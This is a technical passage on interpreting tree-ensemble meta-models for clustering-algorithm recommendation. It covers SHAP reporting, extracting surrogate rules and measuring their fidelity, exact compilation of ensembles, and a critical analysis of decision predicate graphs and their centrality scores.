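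### What a report has to state

Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions reported without their assumptions are underdetermined, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The first seven items are the model and its exact output, the definition and grouping of features, the reference data, the value function, the method of sampling sets, the axioms that hold, and the approximation error. The last three concern evidence: whether the attributions change when the model or its training labels are scrambled, how they score on some measure of faithfulness or stability, and which known problems apply. Sarpong and Commey do not present the list as an agreed standard. Their TreeSHAP example, for a credit-risk model with 14 features, fits in one paragraph. It specifies 1,000 reference cases from the training data, the interventional value function and exact calculation, and notes a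 correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio.

A SHAP analysis of a meta-model should be especially clear about which output it explains, because "SHAP values for the recommender" could refer to the predicted performance of the winning pipeline, its lead over the runner-up, or the final choice. It should describe the background datasets as well as count them, since "100 past datasets" might be a balanced collection or 100 variations on the same few. It should also name the value function, because "TreeSHAP" can refer to either of two. A global ranking should come with the datasets it averages over and a list of closely related meta-features.

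All of this can be stated briefly. For the three trees, it could read: "We explain the share of votes for DBSCAN using interventional Shapley values. The background data contain one dataset for each of the eight combinations of test results, and we evaluate every set of features exactly. The baseline is 0.25. The silhouette contributes 0.375, Hopkins 0.25 and the column count 0.125, for a score of 1."

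## How are global rules extracted from a trained model, and how closely do they match it?

SHAP values explain one prediction at a time, and averaging them ranks the features, but neither shows when the meta-model recommends DBSCAN. That requires a description of the whole model, such as a short list of rules. Researchers get one by training a small tree to imitate the model, by collecting rules from the ensemble's own trees, or by compiling the ensemble into a single equivalent structure. The first two methods usually give an approximation, while compilation gives an exact match that is often too large to read.

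### Training a small tree to imitate the model

A surrogate is a simpler model trained on another model's outputs. To build one for a meta-model:

1. Gather descriptions of many datasets, real or artificial.
2. Run the meta-model on each and record what it recommends. Which algorithm really did best plays no part.
3. Fit a small decision tree to the recommendations, as if they were the right answers.
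4. Compare the tree with the meta-model on descriptions left out of step 3.

TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1995, extracted decision trees from trained neural networks. An ordinary tree learner has fewer examples to work with after every split. Because a trained network can label any input, TREPAN generated more examples wherever a branch had too few. It also allowed tests of the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which can replace several ordinary splits.

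Later methods vary the search more than the idea. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey, write the task as choosing the readable model *g* that minimizes

*L*(*g*, *f*) + *λR*(*g*),

where *f* is the original model, *L* measures how badly the outputs of *g* match those of *f*, and *R* measures the complexity of *g*, for instance by its number of leaves. A larger *λ* gives up more agreement for the sake of simplicity. Most tree learners pick one test at a time and never revisit it, but there are also solvers that find the best possible tree of a given size. Vidal and Ferry point out that these solvers can produce surrogates too, if one replaces the true labels with the model's outputs.

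For meta-models, it is difficult to choose the dataset descriptions from which to extract the rules, which is the first step. A collection of 131 real datasets is only enough for a tree with a few branches. Artificial descriptions can be generated in unlimited numbers, but many describe datasets that cannot exist, and a small tree may use its few leaves on those.

A surrogate with only one test can't match the three-tree example very well. The rules "DBSCAN if the silhouette is at most 0", "DBSCAN if Hopkins is above 0.8" and "always k-means" are quite different descriptions of the ensemble, but each matches its recommendation on six of the eight combinations (75%). A surrogate with two tests can match all eight.

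### Collecting rules from the ensemble's trees

Every path from the top of a tree to a leaf is already a rule. The three trees have nine paths, of which six are distinct because trees 1 and 2 are identical:

| Rule | Trees | Combinations covered | Ensemble recommends the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins at most 0.8 → k-means | 1, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Hopkins above 0.8, silhouette above 0 → k-means | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
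| Hopkins above 0.8, silhouette at most 0 → DBSCAN | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Silhouette above 0 → k-means | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Silhouette at most 0, more than 10 columns → k-means | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Silhouette at most 0, at most 10 columns → DBSCAN | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The last two rules describe tree 3 perfectly, but the other trees outvote it in half the cases. A real forest has thousands of such paths, so the main task is deciding which to keep.

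The inTrees method measures how many training cases each rule covers, how often it is wrong and how many conditions it has. It deletes a condition if the error hardly rises without it, then selects a small set of rules that don't repeat each other. SIRUS, by Clément Bénard and colleagues, is designed mainly for stability. It lets trees split only at a few fixed quantiles of each feature, so that nearly equal thresholds become identical, and keeps the paths that recur most often across a large forest. SIRUS grows its own forest, so its rules don't describe an existing meta-model.

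RuleCOSI+ also creates rules that no tree contains. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) describes how it goes through the trees one by one and combines each rule of the next tree with each rule kept so far, discarding combinations that cover too few cases or are wrong too often. It then picks the best rule, sets aside the cases that rule covers, and repeats this on the remaining cases to produce an ordered list. Finally, it tries to delete conditions from the rules and adds a default rule for cases no other rule covers.

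Joining the DBSCAN rules of trees 1 and 3 gives a rule with three conditions: Hopkins above 0.8, silhouette at most 0 and at most 10 columns. To decide whether a condition can go, RuleCOSI+ uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the rule's error. For a rule that makes no mistakes on *N* cases, the estimate is

*z*² / (*N* + *z*²),

where *z* sets the degree of pessimism and is about 1.15 at one of the settings Obregon tried. Imagine a collection of 80 past datasets, ten for each combination, in which the algorithm that the ensemble recommends really did win every time. The joined rule covers ten of them, for an estimated error of 11.7%. Without the column condition it covers 20, still without a mistake, and the estimate falls to 6.2%, so the condition goes. Deleting either of the others would make half of the covered cases wrong.

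That example assumed that the past results agreed with the ensemble. But both inTrees and RuleCOSI+ evaluate a rule against the true labels of the training cases, not the ensemble's output. If DBSCAN had been the best algorithm for every narrow dataset with a low silhouette, regardless of the dataset's Hopkins statistic, tree 3's rule would be correct for every training case it covers and might be kept. The list would then recommend DBSCAN for some datasets where the ensemble recommends k-means. The extracted list therefore partly describes the ensemble and is partly a new model, fitted to the past data with the ensemble's thresholds.

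### How well the collected rules do

Obregon compared four such methods on 23 datasets of 90 to 17,898 rows. RCProb, the new one, is a revision of RuleCOSI+, and DefragTrees looks for a small number of regions that summarize the ensemble. For random forests, the averages were:

| Model | Match with the forest | Number of rules | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCProb | 0.916 | 20.0 | 0.828 |
| RuleCOSI+ | 0.909 | 35.8 | 0.834 |
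| inTrees | 0.882 | 14.9 | 0.778 |
| DefragTrees | 0.762 | 3.2 | 0.545 |
| Single tree trained on the data | – | 27.8 | 0.828 |
| The forest itself | – | – | 0.851 |

The differences between RCProb and RuleCOSI+ in how closely their rules match the model and in macro-F1 (a measure of predictive quality that gives every class equal weight) are small enough to be noise. RCProb produces fewer rules, with a median reduction of 38.7%, but its rules are longer.

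The single tree was trained without using the forest and predicts about as well as the best extracted rules, so the rules' accuracy on new data isn't evidence that they describe the forest.

RCProb's main purpose is to correct the probabilities attached to the rules. RuleCOSI+ sets each rule's probability to the share of the training cases it covers that have the predicted label, and 72.6% of its rules for random forests had a probability of exactly 1. For rules that covered fewer than ten test cases, the probability was too high by 0.19 on average. This is partly a selection effect, because a search through many candidate rules favors those that did well on the training data by chance.

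If a rule covers five past datasets and DBSCAN won on all of them, RuleCOSI+ gives DBSCAN a probability of 1. RCProb adds as many as five imaginary cases, divided according to the class shares in the leaves the rule came from. If DBSCAN's share is 0.7, the estimate with five added cases is (5 + 3.5)/10 = 0.85. RCProb then combines this with a second estimate, which treats each condition as independent evidence. The second estimate gets more weight as the rule covers more cases, and here its weight is 5/55, or about 9%. Meta-models need this kind of correction more than most models do because, with a hundred or so past datasets, many rules will cover only a handful.

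### Compiling the ensemble exactly

The thresholds in an ensemble divide the space of possible inputs into cells, and the output is constant within each cell, so in principle we can write down exactly what the ensemble does.

With three trees this takes one line. Let T1, T2 and T3 stand for "this tree votes for DBSCAN". The ensemble recommends DBSCAN when at least two trees do:

(T1 and T2) or (T1 and T3) or (T2 and T3).

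Trees 1 and 2 always vote alike, so the expression reduces to T1. This rule, which underlies the SHAP values for the recommendation, selects DBSCAN if and only if Hopkins is above 0.8 and the silhouette is at most 0. The rule does not include the number of columns, although tree 3 tests it, because tree 3 can never change the majority.

This rule describes only the recommendation. The score still depends on the columns, as its SHAP values showed.

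For larger ensembles, *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal and Schiffer, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree with the same output as the ensemble on every possible input. A region where all cells have the same output needs only a leaf. For any other region, the algorithm tries the thresholds that could split it, solves the two parts of each split in the same way, and keeps the split that gives the smallest tree. It stores the result in case the region comes up again. For the recommendation of the three trees, the algorithm gives a tree with two tests and three leaves.

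Vidal and Schiffer proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given ensemble is NP-hard, as Vidal and Ferry note, whereas comparing two single trees is quick. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of cells, since twenty features with five thresholds each produce about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ of them.

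Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, compile forests into logical circuits instead. They first write each tree's vote for a class as a small circuit of "and" and "or" gates. Then they feed these circuits into a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that puts its inputs in order. When the inputs are true or false, the larger of two is "A or B" and the smaller is "A and B", so the network needs only the same two kinds of gate. After sorting, the second output is true exactly when at least two inputs are. For the three trees this output is

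((T1 or T2) and T3) or (T1 and T2),

which is the majority vote.

Ji and Darwiche tested forests of 15 to 100 trees, each at most four levels deep, and no forest took longer than 7.11 seconds. With 1,000 trees, the largest circuit had 3.8 million nodes and took 324 seconds. Nobody can read a circuit that large, and the formula above shows that the method doesn't simplify away the columns by itself. A second form of circuit makes it fast to answer further questions, such as which sets of features are enough to fix an output, or how few features one must change to flip it (fewer than two on average across all their datasets). This form takes much more computation. One forest of only 25 trees required 3,155 seconds and 2.56 million nodes per class.

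An exact representation of a forest can be much smaller or much larger than the forest itself. Ji and Darwiche also list results from an earlier method that compiles forests into decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin. For xd6, a simple dataset with nine features, 100 trees with 2,858 nodes shrank to a diagram with 46 nodes. For waveform-21, which has 21 features, 15 trees with 465 nodes grew to a diagram with about 34 million. A meta-model with dozens of continuous meta-features is probably closer to the second case.

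Born-again trees are large partly because they match the ensemble even where no match is needed. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) reports that these trees contain many regions that don't help classify any actual cases. In a meta-model, such a region might combine silhouettes for four and five clusters that no dataset could have at once. One remedy is to require an exact match only on plausible inputs. Vidal and Ferry describe several ways to do this, including limiting the search to regions that contain data.

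They also describe a method that removes trees from the ensemble but keeps its form. The program finds a small set of tree weights that reproduces the original output on a few inputs, then searches for any input where the two ensembles differ. If it finds one, it adds that input to the set it must match and repeats the process until no such input exists. In our example, tree 1 alone would match the original ensemble on every input.

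### What fidelity measures

Unless the match is exact by construction, we need a measure of how good it is. The usual one is fidelity, the share of test cases in which the rules and the model give the same output:

fidelity = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**[*g*(*xᵢ*) = *f*(*xᵢ*)],

where *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's recommendation for test case *i*, *g*(*xᵢ*) is that of the rules, and **1**[…] is 1 if they agree and 0 if not. The "match" column in the table of Obregon's results is fidelity.

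Fidelity of 92% sounds high. But if a meta-model recommends k-means for 92 of 100 datasets and DBSCAN for the other eight, the rule "always k-means" reaches 92% and is wrong about every dataset that makes the meta-model worth having. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement we would expect by chance, given how often each side gives each answer. "Always k-means" gets a kappa of 0. If the rules also recommend DBSCAN for eight of the 100 datasets and still agree on 92, kappa is 0.46. If both sides are split evenly between the two algorithms, the same 92% gives 0.84. Reporting fidelity separately for each recommendation is even more informative, and easier to understand.

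It is also useful to compare how often the extracted rules agree with the model and how often a tree trained on the true labels does. Two good models often agree because both are right. If each is right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 74.5% of cases. The real figure is usually higher because models tend to fail on the same hard cases. The rules' agreement with the model shows that they have captured something particular to it only if it exceeds the label-trained tree's agreement.

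Fidelity also depends on the test data. The rule "DBSCAN if the silhouette is at most 0" has a fidelity of 75% over our eight combinations, but 100% in a laboratory where every dataset has a high Hopkins statistic and 50% in one where every dataset has a low silhouette. Sampling error is also large when there are few datasets. If the test set is a fifth of 131 datasets, or 26, and the rules agree with the model on 24 of them, a 95% confidence interval for the true fidelity runs from about 76% to 98%.

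Perfect fidelity still doesn't show that the rules use the same features as the model. If the datasets with a high Hopkins statistic in a collection happen to be exactly the ones with at most 10 columns, the rule "DBSCAN if the silhouette is at most 0 and there are at most 10 columns" matches every recommendation, even though the recommendation doesn't depend on the number of columns. Adding eight columns of zeros to the example dataset switches the rule's output to k-means, but the meta-model still recommends DBSCAN.

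### A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.921

In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) present a tool for answering questions about decision trees, including trees that stand in for another model. In one demonstration, they trained an XGBoost model on Adult, a census dataset, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They fitted a surrogate decision tree to it, with at most three tests per path. On data held out from training, the tree's predictions matched XGBoost's in 92.1% of cases.

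State and colleagues compared the surrogate tree with a tree of the same depth trained directly on the incomes. For one person, the surrogate's rule predicted an income of more than $50,000 based on capital gains above 7,073.5 and an education level of at most 12.5. The other tree used capital gains above 7,055.5 and an age above 20. State and colleagues, who describe the surrogate as "alias the XGB model", conclude that the reasons behind the two models' predictions differ.

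The 92.1% shows that the surrogate usually gives the same answer as XGBoost, and the rule's own fidelity of 0.994 shows that XGBoost almost always predicts a high income for people who fit the rule. Neither figure shows that education affected XGBoost's prediction for this person, since capital gains that large may be enough by themselves. Changing the education level in XGBoost's input and looking at the output would test this. The baseline for agreement is also fairly high, because about three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, and a rule that always predicted this would agree with XGBoost most of the time.

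Deeper surrogates matched XGBoost a little better, with fidelity of 94.0% at depth 4 and 94.8% at depth 5, but had longer rules. On other datasets, fidelity at depth 3 ranged from 76.7% (South German Credit) to 98.3% (Give Me Some Credit), so there is no typical value.

Adding conditions to a rule can change its fidelity substantially, so State and colleagues' tool estimates the fidelity again by drawing 10,000 points uniformly from the narrower region and running the original model on each. They acknowledge that uniform sampling ignores correlations between features, so the estimate can differ from the fidelity on real cases.

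They also fitted surrogates to the neighborhood of single cases. On South German Credit, these surrogates reached a fidelity of 95.2%, but for 35% of the cases the tool could not produce a rule for the opposite outcome. The researchers attribute this to some neighborhoods being too narrow to contain both outcomes. In such a neighborhood, a surrogate that always predicts the same outcome can match the model perfectly, but it does not show where the prediction changes.

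### Do the rules survive a new sample?

If we retrain a meta-model on a slightly different collection, its extracted rules may differ because the model itself has changed. A surrogate's rules can also change while the model stays the same, because we fitted it to a different sample of inputs. In the collection where Hopkins and the column count coincide, a tree learner can split on either equally well, and a single extra dataset can decide which appears in the rule. Exact compilation avoids this sampling variation because it uses no sample.

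There is little direct evidence on how much rules change when the training data changes. State and colleagues split the Adult dataset into two halves and trained a tree of depth 3 on each. For one person, the two trees gave rules that used the same three features and differed only in the capital gains threshold (5,095.5 versus 5,119.0). This is reassuring, but each half contains over 20,000 people, and the trees learned directly from the data instead of imitating an ensemble. We can't expect the same stability from a meta-model with 131 rows and many near-duplicate features. Its builders can check by repeating the whole procedure on resampled collections and counting how many rules reappear. Counting close thresholds as equal, as SIRUS does, would keep trivial differences from making the rules look less stable than they are.

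### Tests that go beyond matching outputs

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Fidelity is one of seven qualities in their scheme, which also include simplicity, coverage and consistency. They stress that an explanation can look plausible without being correct. An expert who reads an odd rule, such as "at most 10 columns, so DBSCAN", also can't tell whether the meta-model is flawed or the extraction failed.

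Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set a higher bar. They studied neural networks that take in a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without any further training, and they proposed a simple rule for how each network arrives at its answer. They call a rule faithful if it meets four conditions:

- its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's;
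- its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's;
- its predictions agree with the network's with a kappa of at least 0.8;
- it survives an intervention on the network that preserves only the parts the rule names.

For the network TabPFNv2, the rule is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the attention each row receives at one layer. When Biloš and colleagues made the attention at that layer uniform, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always guessing the most common class. The network therefore depends on that attention pattern, though they add that later layers may also contribute. For another network, TabICLv2, the rule is to choose the class whose average representation is nearest. Replacing this with the voting rule lowered accuracy by about 40 points, even though the two networks are almost equally accurate.

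The rules met all four conditions on 40 of 49 datasets for TabPFNv2 and on 43 for TabICLv2. A third network, Mitra, did not meet the standard because its voting rule was 4.5 points less accurate than the network. But over all 49 datasets, the voting rule for TabPFNv2 was 5.0 points less accurate than its network, a larger gap than Mitra's. If that average comes from the same runs as the count of 40, TabPFNv2's gap on the nine failing datasets must average about 14 points or more. The match was also weaker on problems with many classes. A meta-model that chooses among hundreds of pipelines may be hard to summarize for the same reason.

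The numerical limits are conventions, as Biloš and colleagues say, but intervening also works well on tree ensembles, where it takes little compute. We can hold every feature that the rules leave out at a fixed value and check whether the recommendations stay the same. We can also move a feature that the rules use across its threshold and check whether the recommendation changes as the rules imply. The exact rule for the three trees passes both checks, but the rule with the silhouette and the column count fails them, even on the collection where its fidelity is 100%.

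### When an approximation is good enough

Cynthia Rudin argues that an approximate surrogate adds opacity and possible error, and that people should use a readable model from the start for high-stakes decisions. This is often easy to do with meta-models. In Obregon's comparison, a single tree scored only about two points of macro-F1 below the forest. In the clustering benchmark of Xiao and colleagues, the best meta-model gained about one point over always making the same choice, so a readable tree that only matched that constant choice would score about one point lower than the best meta-model.

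Some people inherit a model they can't replace, and for them a surrogate with a known error can be enough. Someone who wants to predict what the recommender will recommend for next month's datasets needs high fidelity on similar datasets, but the rules don't have to use the same features as the model. Someone looking for shortcuts can use a rough surrogate to find suspicious rules and then test each one on the model itself. Checking a false alarm takes a few minutes, but they will miss any shortcut that the surrogate leaves out.

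Biloš and colleagues defend their rules as simple descriptions that can be proved wrong, not as claims about the model's internal computation. For example, their voting rule implies that flipping the labels of the rows that get the most attention will damage TabPFNv2's predictions, and it does. Builders of a surrogate for a meta-model can justify trust in it the same way, by using it to predict how the recommendation will respond to a change they haven't tried yet.

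## How does a decision predicate graph work, and how should its scores be read?

A decision predicate graph (DPG) merges an ensemble's paths into one network in which each threshold test appears only once. By default it includes every path, whereas rule lists keep only a few. Arrighi and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 for tree ensembles that sort cases into classes. They use the network to rank the tests by importance and to describe which cases belong to each class.

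### Building the graph

A predicate is one threshold test together with its result, such as "silhouette at most 0". "Silhouette above 0" is a separate predicate. The graph takes three steps to build:

1. Send every training case down every tree, and write down the predicates it satisfies in order, ending with the outcome at the leaf.
2. Make each distinct predicate and each outcome a node. If the same predicate occurs in several trees, it still gets only one node.
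3. Draw an arrow between two nodes whenever a case satisfies one directly after the other in some tree. The weight of the arrow is the number of times this happens, over all cases and all trees.

In the three-tree example, with one past dataset for each of the eight combinations, there are 24 runs of a dataset through a tree. They produce eight nodes and nine arrows:

| From | To | Weight | Trees |
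|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins at most 0.8 | k-means | 8 | 1, 2 |
| Hopkins above 0.8 | silhouette at most 0 | 4 | 1, 2 |
| Hopkins above 0.8 | silhouette above 0 | 4 | 1, 2 |
| Silhouette at most 0 | DBSCAN | 4 | 1, 2 |
| Silhouette above 0 | k-means | 8 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Silhouette at most 0 | at most 10 columns | 2 | 3 |
| Silhouette at most 0 | more than 10 columns | 2 | 3 |
| At most 10 columns | DBSCAN | 2 | 3 |
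| More than 10 columns | k-means | 2 | 3 |

The last column is there to help the reader. The graph itself doesn't record which tree an arrow came from.

How the software rounds thresholds affects what ends up in the graph. Trees rarely choose exactly the same threshold for a continuous feature, so few predicates would merge without some rounding. DPG's code rounds thresholds to six decimal places by default, and some of the project's examples use two. It rounds before it sends the cases down the trees, which can put a case on the wrong branch. If a tree's real threshold is 0.804 and the software rounds it to 0.80, a dataset with a Hopkins statistic of 0.802 goes down the branch for high values, although the model sends it down the branch for low values. Many meta-features lie between 0 and 1, so two decimal places is fairly coarse for them.

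The other setting removes any complete path that accounts for less than a chosen share of all runs. The default share is so small that it removes nothing, but the Iris example in the DPG project's introduction uses 0.1%. With five trees and 150 flowers, there are 750 runs, so the cutoff is below one run and the software keeps every path. A meta-model with 500 trees and 131 past datasets has 65,500 runs, so at 0.1% a path would have to occur at least 66 times. If each tree has 30 leaves, a typical leaf receives four or five datasets, so the cutoff would remove almost every path, apart from short ones and ones that recur in many trees.

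### Two different models with the same graph

A route through the graph can lead to a different algorithm from the one the meta-model recommends, so it can't be read as a rule. For example, one route goes from "Hopkins above 0.8" to "silhouette at most 0", then to "more than 10 columns", and ends at k-means. For datasets with these three properties, however, the meta-model recommends DBSCAN, by two votes to one.

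No tree contains this route. Its first arrow comes from trees 1 and 2, and the other two come from tree 3. It is a recombined path, which exists only because the trees share the node for a low silhouette. Of the nine routes from a tree's first test to an outcome, three are not complete paths in any tree.

One might hope that the weights would show which routes are real. They don't. Consider a second ensemble, also with three trees:

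- Two identical trees vote for DBSCAN if Hopkins is above 0.8, the silhouette is at most 0 and there are at most 10 columns. They apply the tests in that order and vote for k-means if any of them fails.
- One tree votes for DBSCAN if the silhouette is at most 0, and otherwise for k-means.

Running the same eight datasets through these trees and counting the arrows gives the same nodes, arrows and weights as in the table above. But for a dataset with a high Hopkins statistic, a low silhouette and 12 columns, the second ensemble recommends k-means, while the first recommends DBSCAN. Since the two graphs are identical, no score computed from the graph alone can distinguish these models. In the second model, the route through "more than 10 columns" is a real path that gives the right recommendation.

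We worked out this comparison from the published definition; it doesn't come from Arrighi and colleagues. The *Quickstart* in DPG's current documentation does acknowledge the underlying problem, warning that arrows from A to B and from B to C can appear in the graph even if no run through a single tree ever went from A to B to C.

Arrighi and colleagues criticize several earlier methods for losing information when they simplify a forest, and present the DPG as a way to avoid this. But merging steps in the DPG also loses information about which steps belong together. They also compare the DPG with the algebraic decision diagrams of Gossen and Steffen, which combine the trees into one diagram that can represent the majority vote. They object that these diagrams ignore how often training cases use each branch and become hard to read with as few as 20 trees. These objections are fair, but a diagram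 of the majority vote would distinguish our two ensembles.

### Class constraints

Arrighi and colleagues use the graph to derive constraints for each class, which are intervals that the feature values of its cases should fall in. They list every predicate with a route to that class. For each feature, the lower end of the interval is the smallest threshold in any "above" predicate on the list, and the upper end is the largest threshold in any "at most" predicate. If the list has no predicate of one kind for a feature, the interval has no limit on that side.

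For DBSCAN, the list contains "Hopkins above 0.8", "silhouette at most 0" and "at most 10 columns", and these are also the constraints. The first two are right, but the third makes a small number of columns look necessary when the exact rule for the recommendation doesn't mention columns.

For k-means, the definition gives a stranger result. Both Hopkins predicates have a route to k-means, so the interval is

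0.8 < Hopkins ≤ 0.8,

which no number satisfies. The silhouette has the same problem. Yet the meta-model recommends k-means for six of the eight combinations. The definition is supposed to produce the widest possible interval, and here that should have been no restriction.

With many thresholds per feature, the intervals are no longer empty, but they have the same weakness. When predicates from both sides of a feature's tests lead to a class, the interval shows only how far apart the forest's thresholds are, not where the cases of that class lie.

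One of the published tests shows what happens in a large forest. Arrighi and colleagues generated an artificial problem with 1,000 cases, 16 features and four classes, and trained a forest of 100 trees, which classified 66% of the test cases correctly. The intervals for feature F1 were:

| Class | Interval for F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −5.87 to 5.74 |
| 1 | −5.79 to 5.72 |
| 2 | −5.76 to 5.72 |
| 3 | −5.76 to 5.72 |

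Other features that have intervals for several classes show the same pattern. Someone who knows only that a case has an F1 of 2 can't infer anything about its class from this table, although Arrighi and colleagues present the intervals as ranges in which a case's features should lie for it to be assigned correctly to its class. The forest is much more accurate than guessing, which would be right about 25% of the time, so it uses differences between the classes that the constraints don't show.

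The results are better for Iris, a classic dataset of 150 flowers from three species, described by the length and width of their petals and sepals. A forest of five trees classified all 45 test flowers correctly. For setosa, the easiest species to recognize, the constraints are a petal width of at most 1.65 cm and a petal length of at most 2.50 cm. Every setosa flower in the dataset meets both constraints, since their petals are at most 0.6 cm wide and 1.9 cm long. The width limit is much too loose to identify setosa by itself, but the length limit excludes all the other flowers.

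The published table also includes a set of constraints with both lower and upper limits, among them a sepal length between 5.75 and 6.05 cm, a range of only 3 mm. Sepal length ranges from 4.9 to 7.0 cm in versicolor and from 4.9 to 7.9 cm in virginica, the other two species. Fewer than one in five flowers of either species falls within the 3 mm range, so it can't be a requirement for classifying a flower as either one, whichever species the constraints are meant to describe.

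*Close to Reality* (2026) uses constraints from DPGs to decide which artificial cases a program may add to a training set when one class is rare. It describes them as conditions that consistently lead to a class, which is stricter than having some path to it. A program that applied the three-tree model's constraints literally would never generate a DBSCAN case with more than 10 columns. A meta-model trained on the enlarged set could then learn the column count as a shortcut, with more support in the data than the original model had.

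### Local reaching centrality

The score that researchers report most often for a predicate is its local reaching centrality (LRC). In its simplest form, it is the share of the other nodes that one can reach by following arrows:

LRC(*v*) = (number of other nodes reachable from *v*) / (*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of nodes. From "Hopkins above 0.8" we can reach every node except "Hopkins at most 0.8", so its LRC is 6/7. From "silhouette at most 0" we can reach both column predicates and both outcomes, which gives 4/7. The other four predicates lead to a single outcome and get 1/7 each.

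Arrighi and colleagues interpret the LRC as a kind of feature importance that also includes the threshold. The example gives two reasons to be careful with this interpretation. First, part of the score for Hopkins comes from recombined paths, because no tree that tests Hopkins also tests the columns. Second, the score depends heavily on the order of the tests. If we rebuild trees 1 and 2 so that they test the silhouette first, all their votes stay the same, but the LRC of "silhouette at most 0" rises from 4/7 to 6/7 and that of "Hopkins above 0.8" falls from 6/7 to 1/7.

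We saw the same kind of dependence in path-dependent SHAP. Here it follows directly from the definition of the LRC, since a predicate near the top of a tree has more nodes below it. Tree learners usually put the tests that best separate the training cases near the top, so the LRC will often agree with other measures of importance. The LRC also doesn't show which outcome a predicate favors. "Hopkins above 0.8" leads to DBSCAN in some runs and k-means in others, and both count as reachable nodes.

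### Why an LRC can be greater than 1

The highest published LRC for Iris is 1.531, for a petal width of at most 1.65 cm, and the highest for the four-class problem is 15.812, for the predicate "F7 at most 1.62". Both are above 1, the maximum for a share, because they come from a weighted version of LRC.

DPG uses NetworkX, a Python library of graph algorithms, to compute the weighted LRC of a node. For each node that can be reached from it, NetworkX finds the shortest route, where heavier arrows count as shorter, and averages the weights of the arrows on that route. It then adds up these averages, divides the sum by the mean weight of all arrows in the graph, and divides again by *N* − 1. If all arrows have the same weight, the result is the ordinary share of other nodes that can be reached. If the arrows on a route are on average heavier than the graph's mean, the route's destination counts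 as more than one node.

For the three trees with one dataset per combination, the weighted LRC of "Hopkins above 0.8" happens to be 6/7 again. Now change the collection so that six of the eight datasets have a high Hopkins statistic, three of them with a low silhouette. Of the two others, one has a low silhouette, and half of the four low-silhouette datasets have at most 10 columns. The averages along the routes from "Hopkins above 0.8" are 6, 6, 6, 8, 4 and 4, which add up to 34. The mean weight of an arrow is 40/9, or about 4.44. The weighted LRC is therefore

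34 / 4.44 / 7 ≈ 1.09.

The score rose because more of the past datasets went through that part of the graph. The trees and their recommendations haven't changed.

A weighted LRC is not a percentage, and comparing it across models makes little sense. The score of 15.8 in the four-class problem doesn't mean that the predicate matters ten times as much as the leading one for Iris. Large forests contain many rarely used arrows, which lower the mean, so the frequently used arrows near the tops of trees probably look very heavy by comparison. The top eight scores in the four-class problem range only from 12.9 to 15.8, so I wouldn't read much into their order without repeating the analysis on resampled data.

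### A second definition of LRC

Camilo da Silva and colleagues, who apply DPGs to clustering recommenders, define the LRC differently. Their formula is

LRC(*pᵢ*) = Σₓ **1**[*pᵢ* is satisfied in the path to *f*(*x*)],

which counts the datasets that satisfy predicate *pᵢ* on their way to an output. It doesn't involve reaching anything. In the three-tree example, "Hopkins above 0.8" and "silhouette at most 0" would tie at 4.

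The formula as printed gives a count, which must be a whole number, so it can't have produced the LRCs in the same paper's introductory example, 1.6600 for "Hopkins above 0.85" and 1.3773 for "silhouette at most 0". These scores are more plausibly weighted LRCs as originally defined, since they look like them and the paper cites Arrighi and colleagues for the method. A reader who relied on the printed formula would mistake them for a measure of how many datasets a test applies to.

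### Betweenness and communities

Betweenness centrality measures how often a node lies on the way between others. For every pair of nodes *s* and *t*, take the fraction of the shortest routes from *s* to *t* that pass through node *v*, and add up these fractions:

BC(*v*) = Σ *σ*(*s*, *t* | *v*) / *σ*(*s*, *t*).

Arrighi and colleagues suggest that predicates with a high value are bottlenecks, on which many of the trees' decisions depend. In our example, "silhouette at most 0" scores 3 before any scaling, and "Hopkins above 0.8" scores 0 because no arrow leads to it. The LRC ranks these two predicates in the opposite order. Both scores are the same in the second ensemble of the earlier comparison.

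The two rankings also differ on Iris. The predicate with the highest betweenness is a petal length above 4.85 cm, which is not among the eight predicates with the highest LRC. Only one predicate, a petal width above 1.55 cm, is in the top eight of both rankings. The scores measure different things, so calling a predicate "the most important" is meaningful only if the score is specified.

Communities are groups of nodes with many connections among themselves and few to the rest of the graph. To find them, the software gives every node its own label, then repeatedly replaces each node's label with the most common one among its neighbors until the labels stop changing. On Iris, this produced one community per species. The setosa community had three predicates, and the other two had 23 and 18. Arrighi and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that versicolor and virginica are harder to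 separate, which is correct.

For the four-class problem, the communities contained 14,367 predicates in total. Each community had between 2,100 and 7,767 predicates and involved all 16 features. This shows that the forest is complicated, but nobody could use so many predicates to work out how it recognizes a particular class.

### Graphs without thresholds

*Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (Ceschin, Arrighi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to a model that detects outliers. An isolation forest splits the data on randomly chosen features and thresholds until each case is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. Unusual cases tend to be alone after only a few splits, so a short average path marks a case as an outlier.

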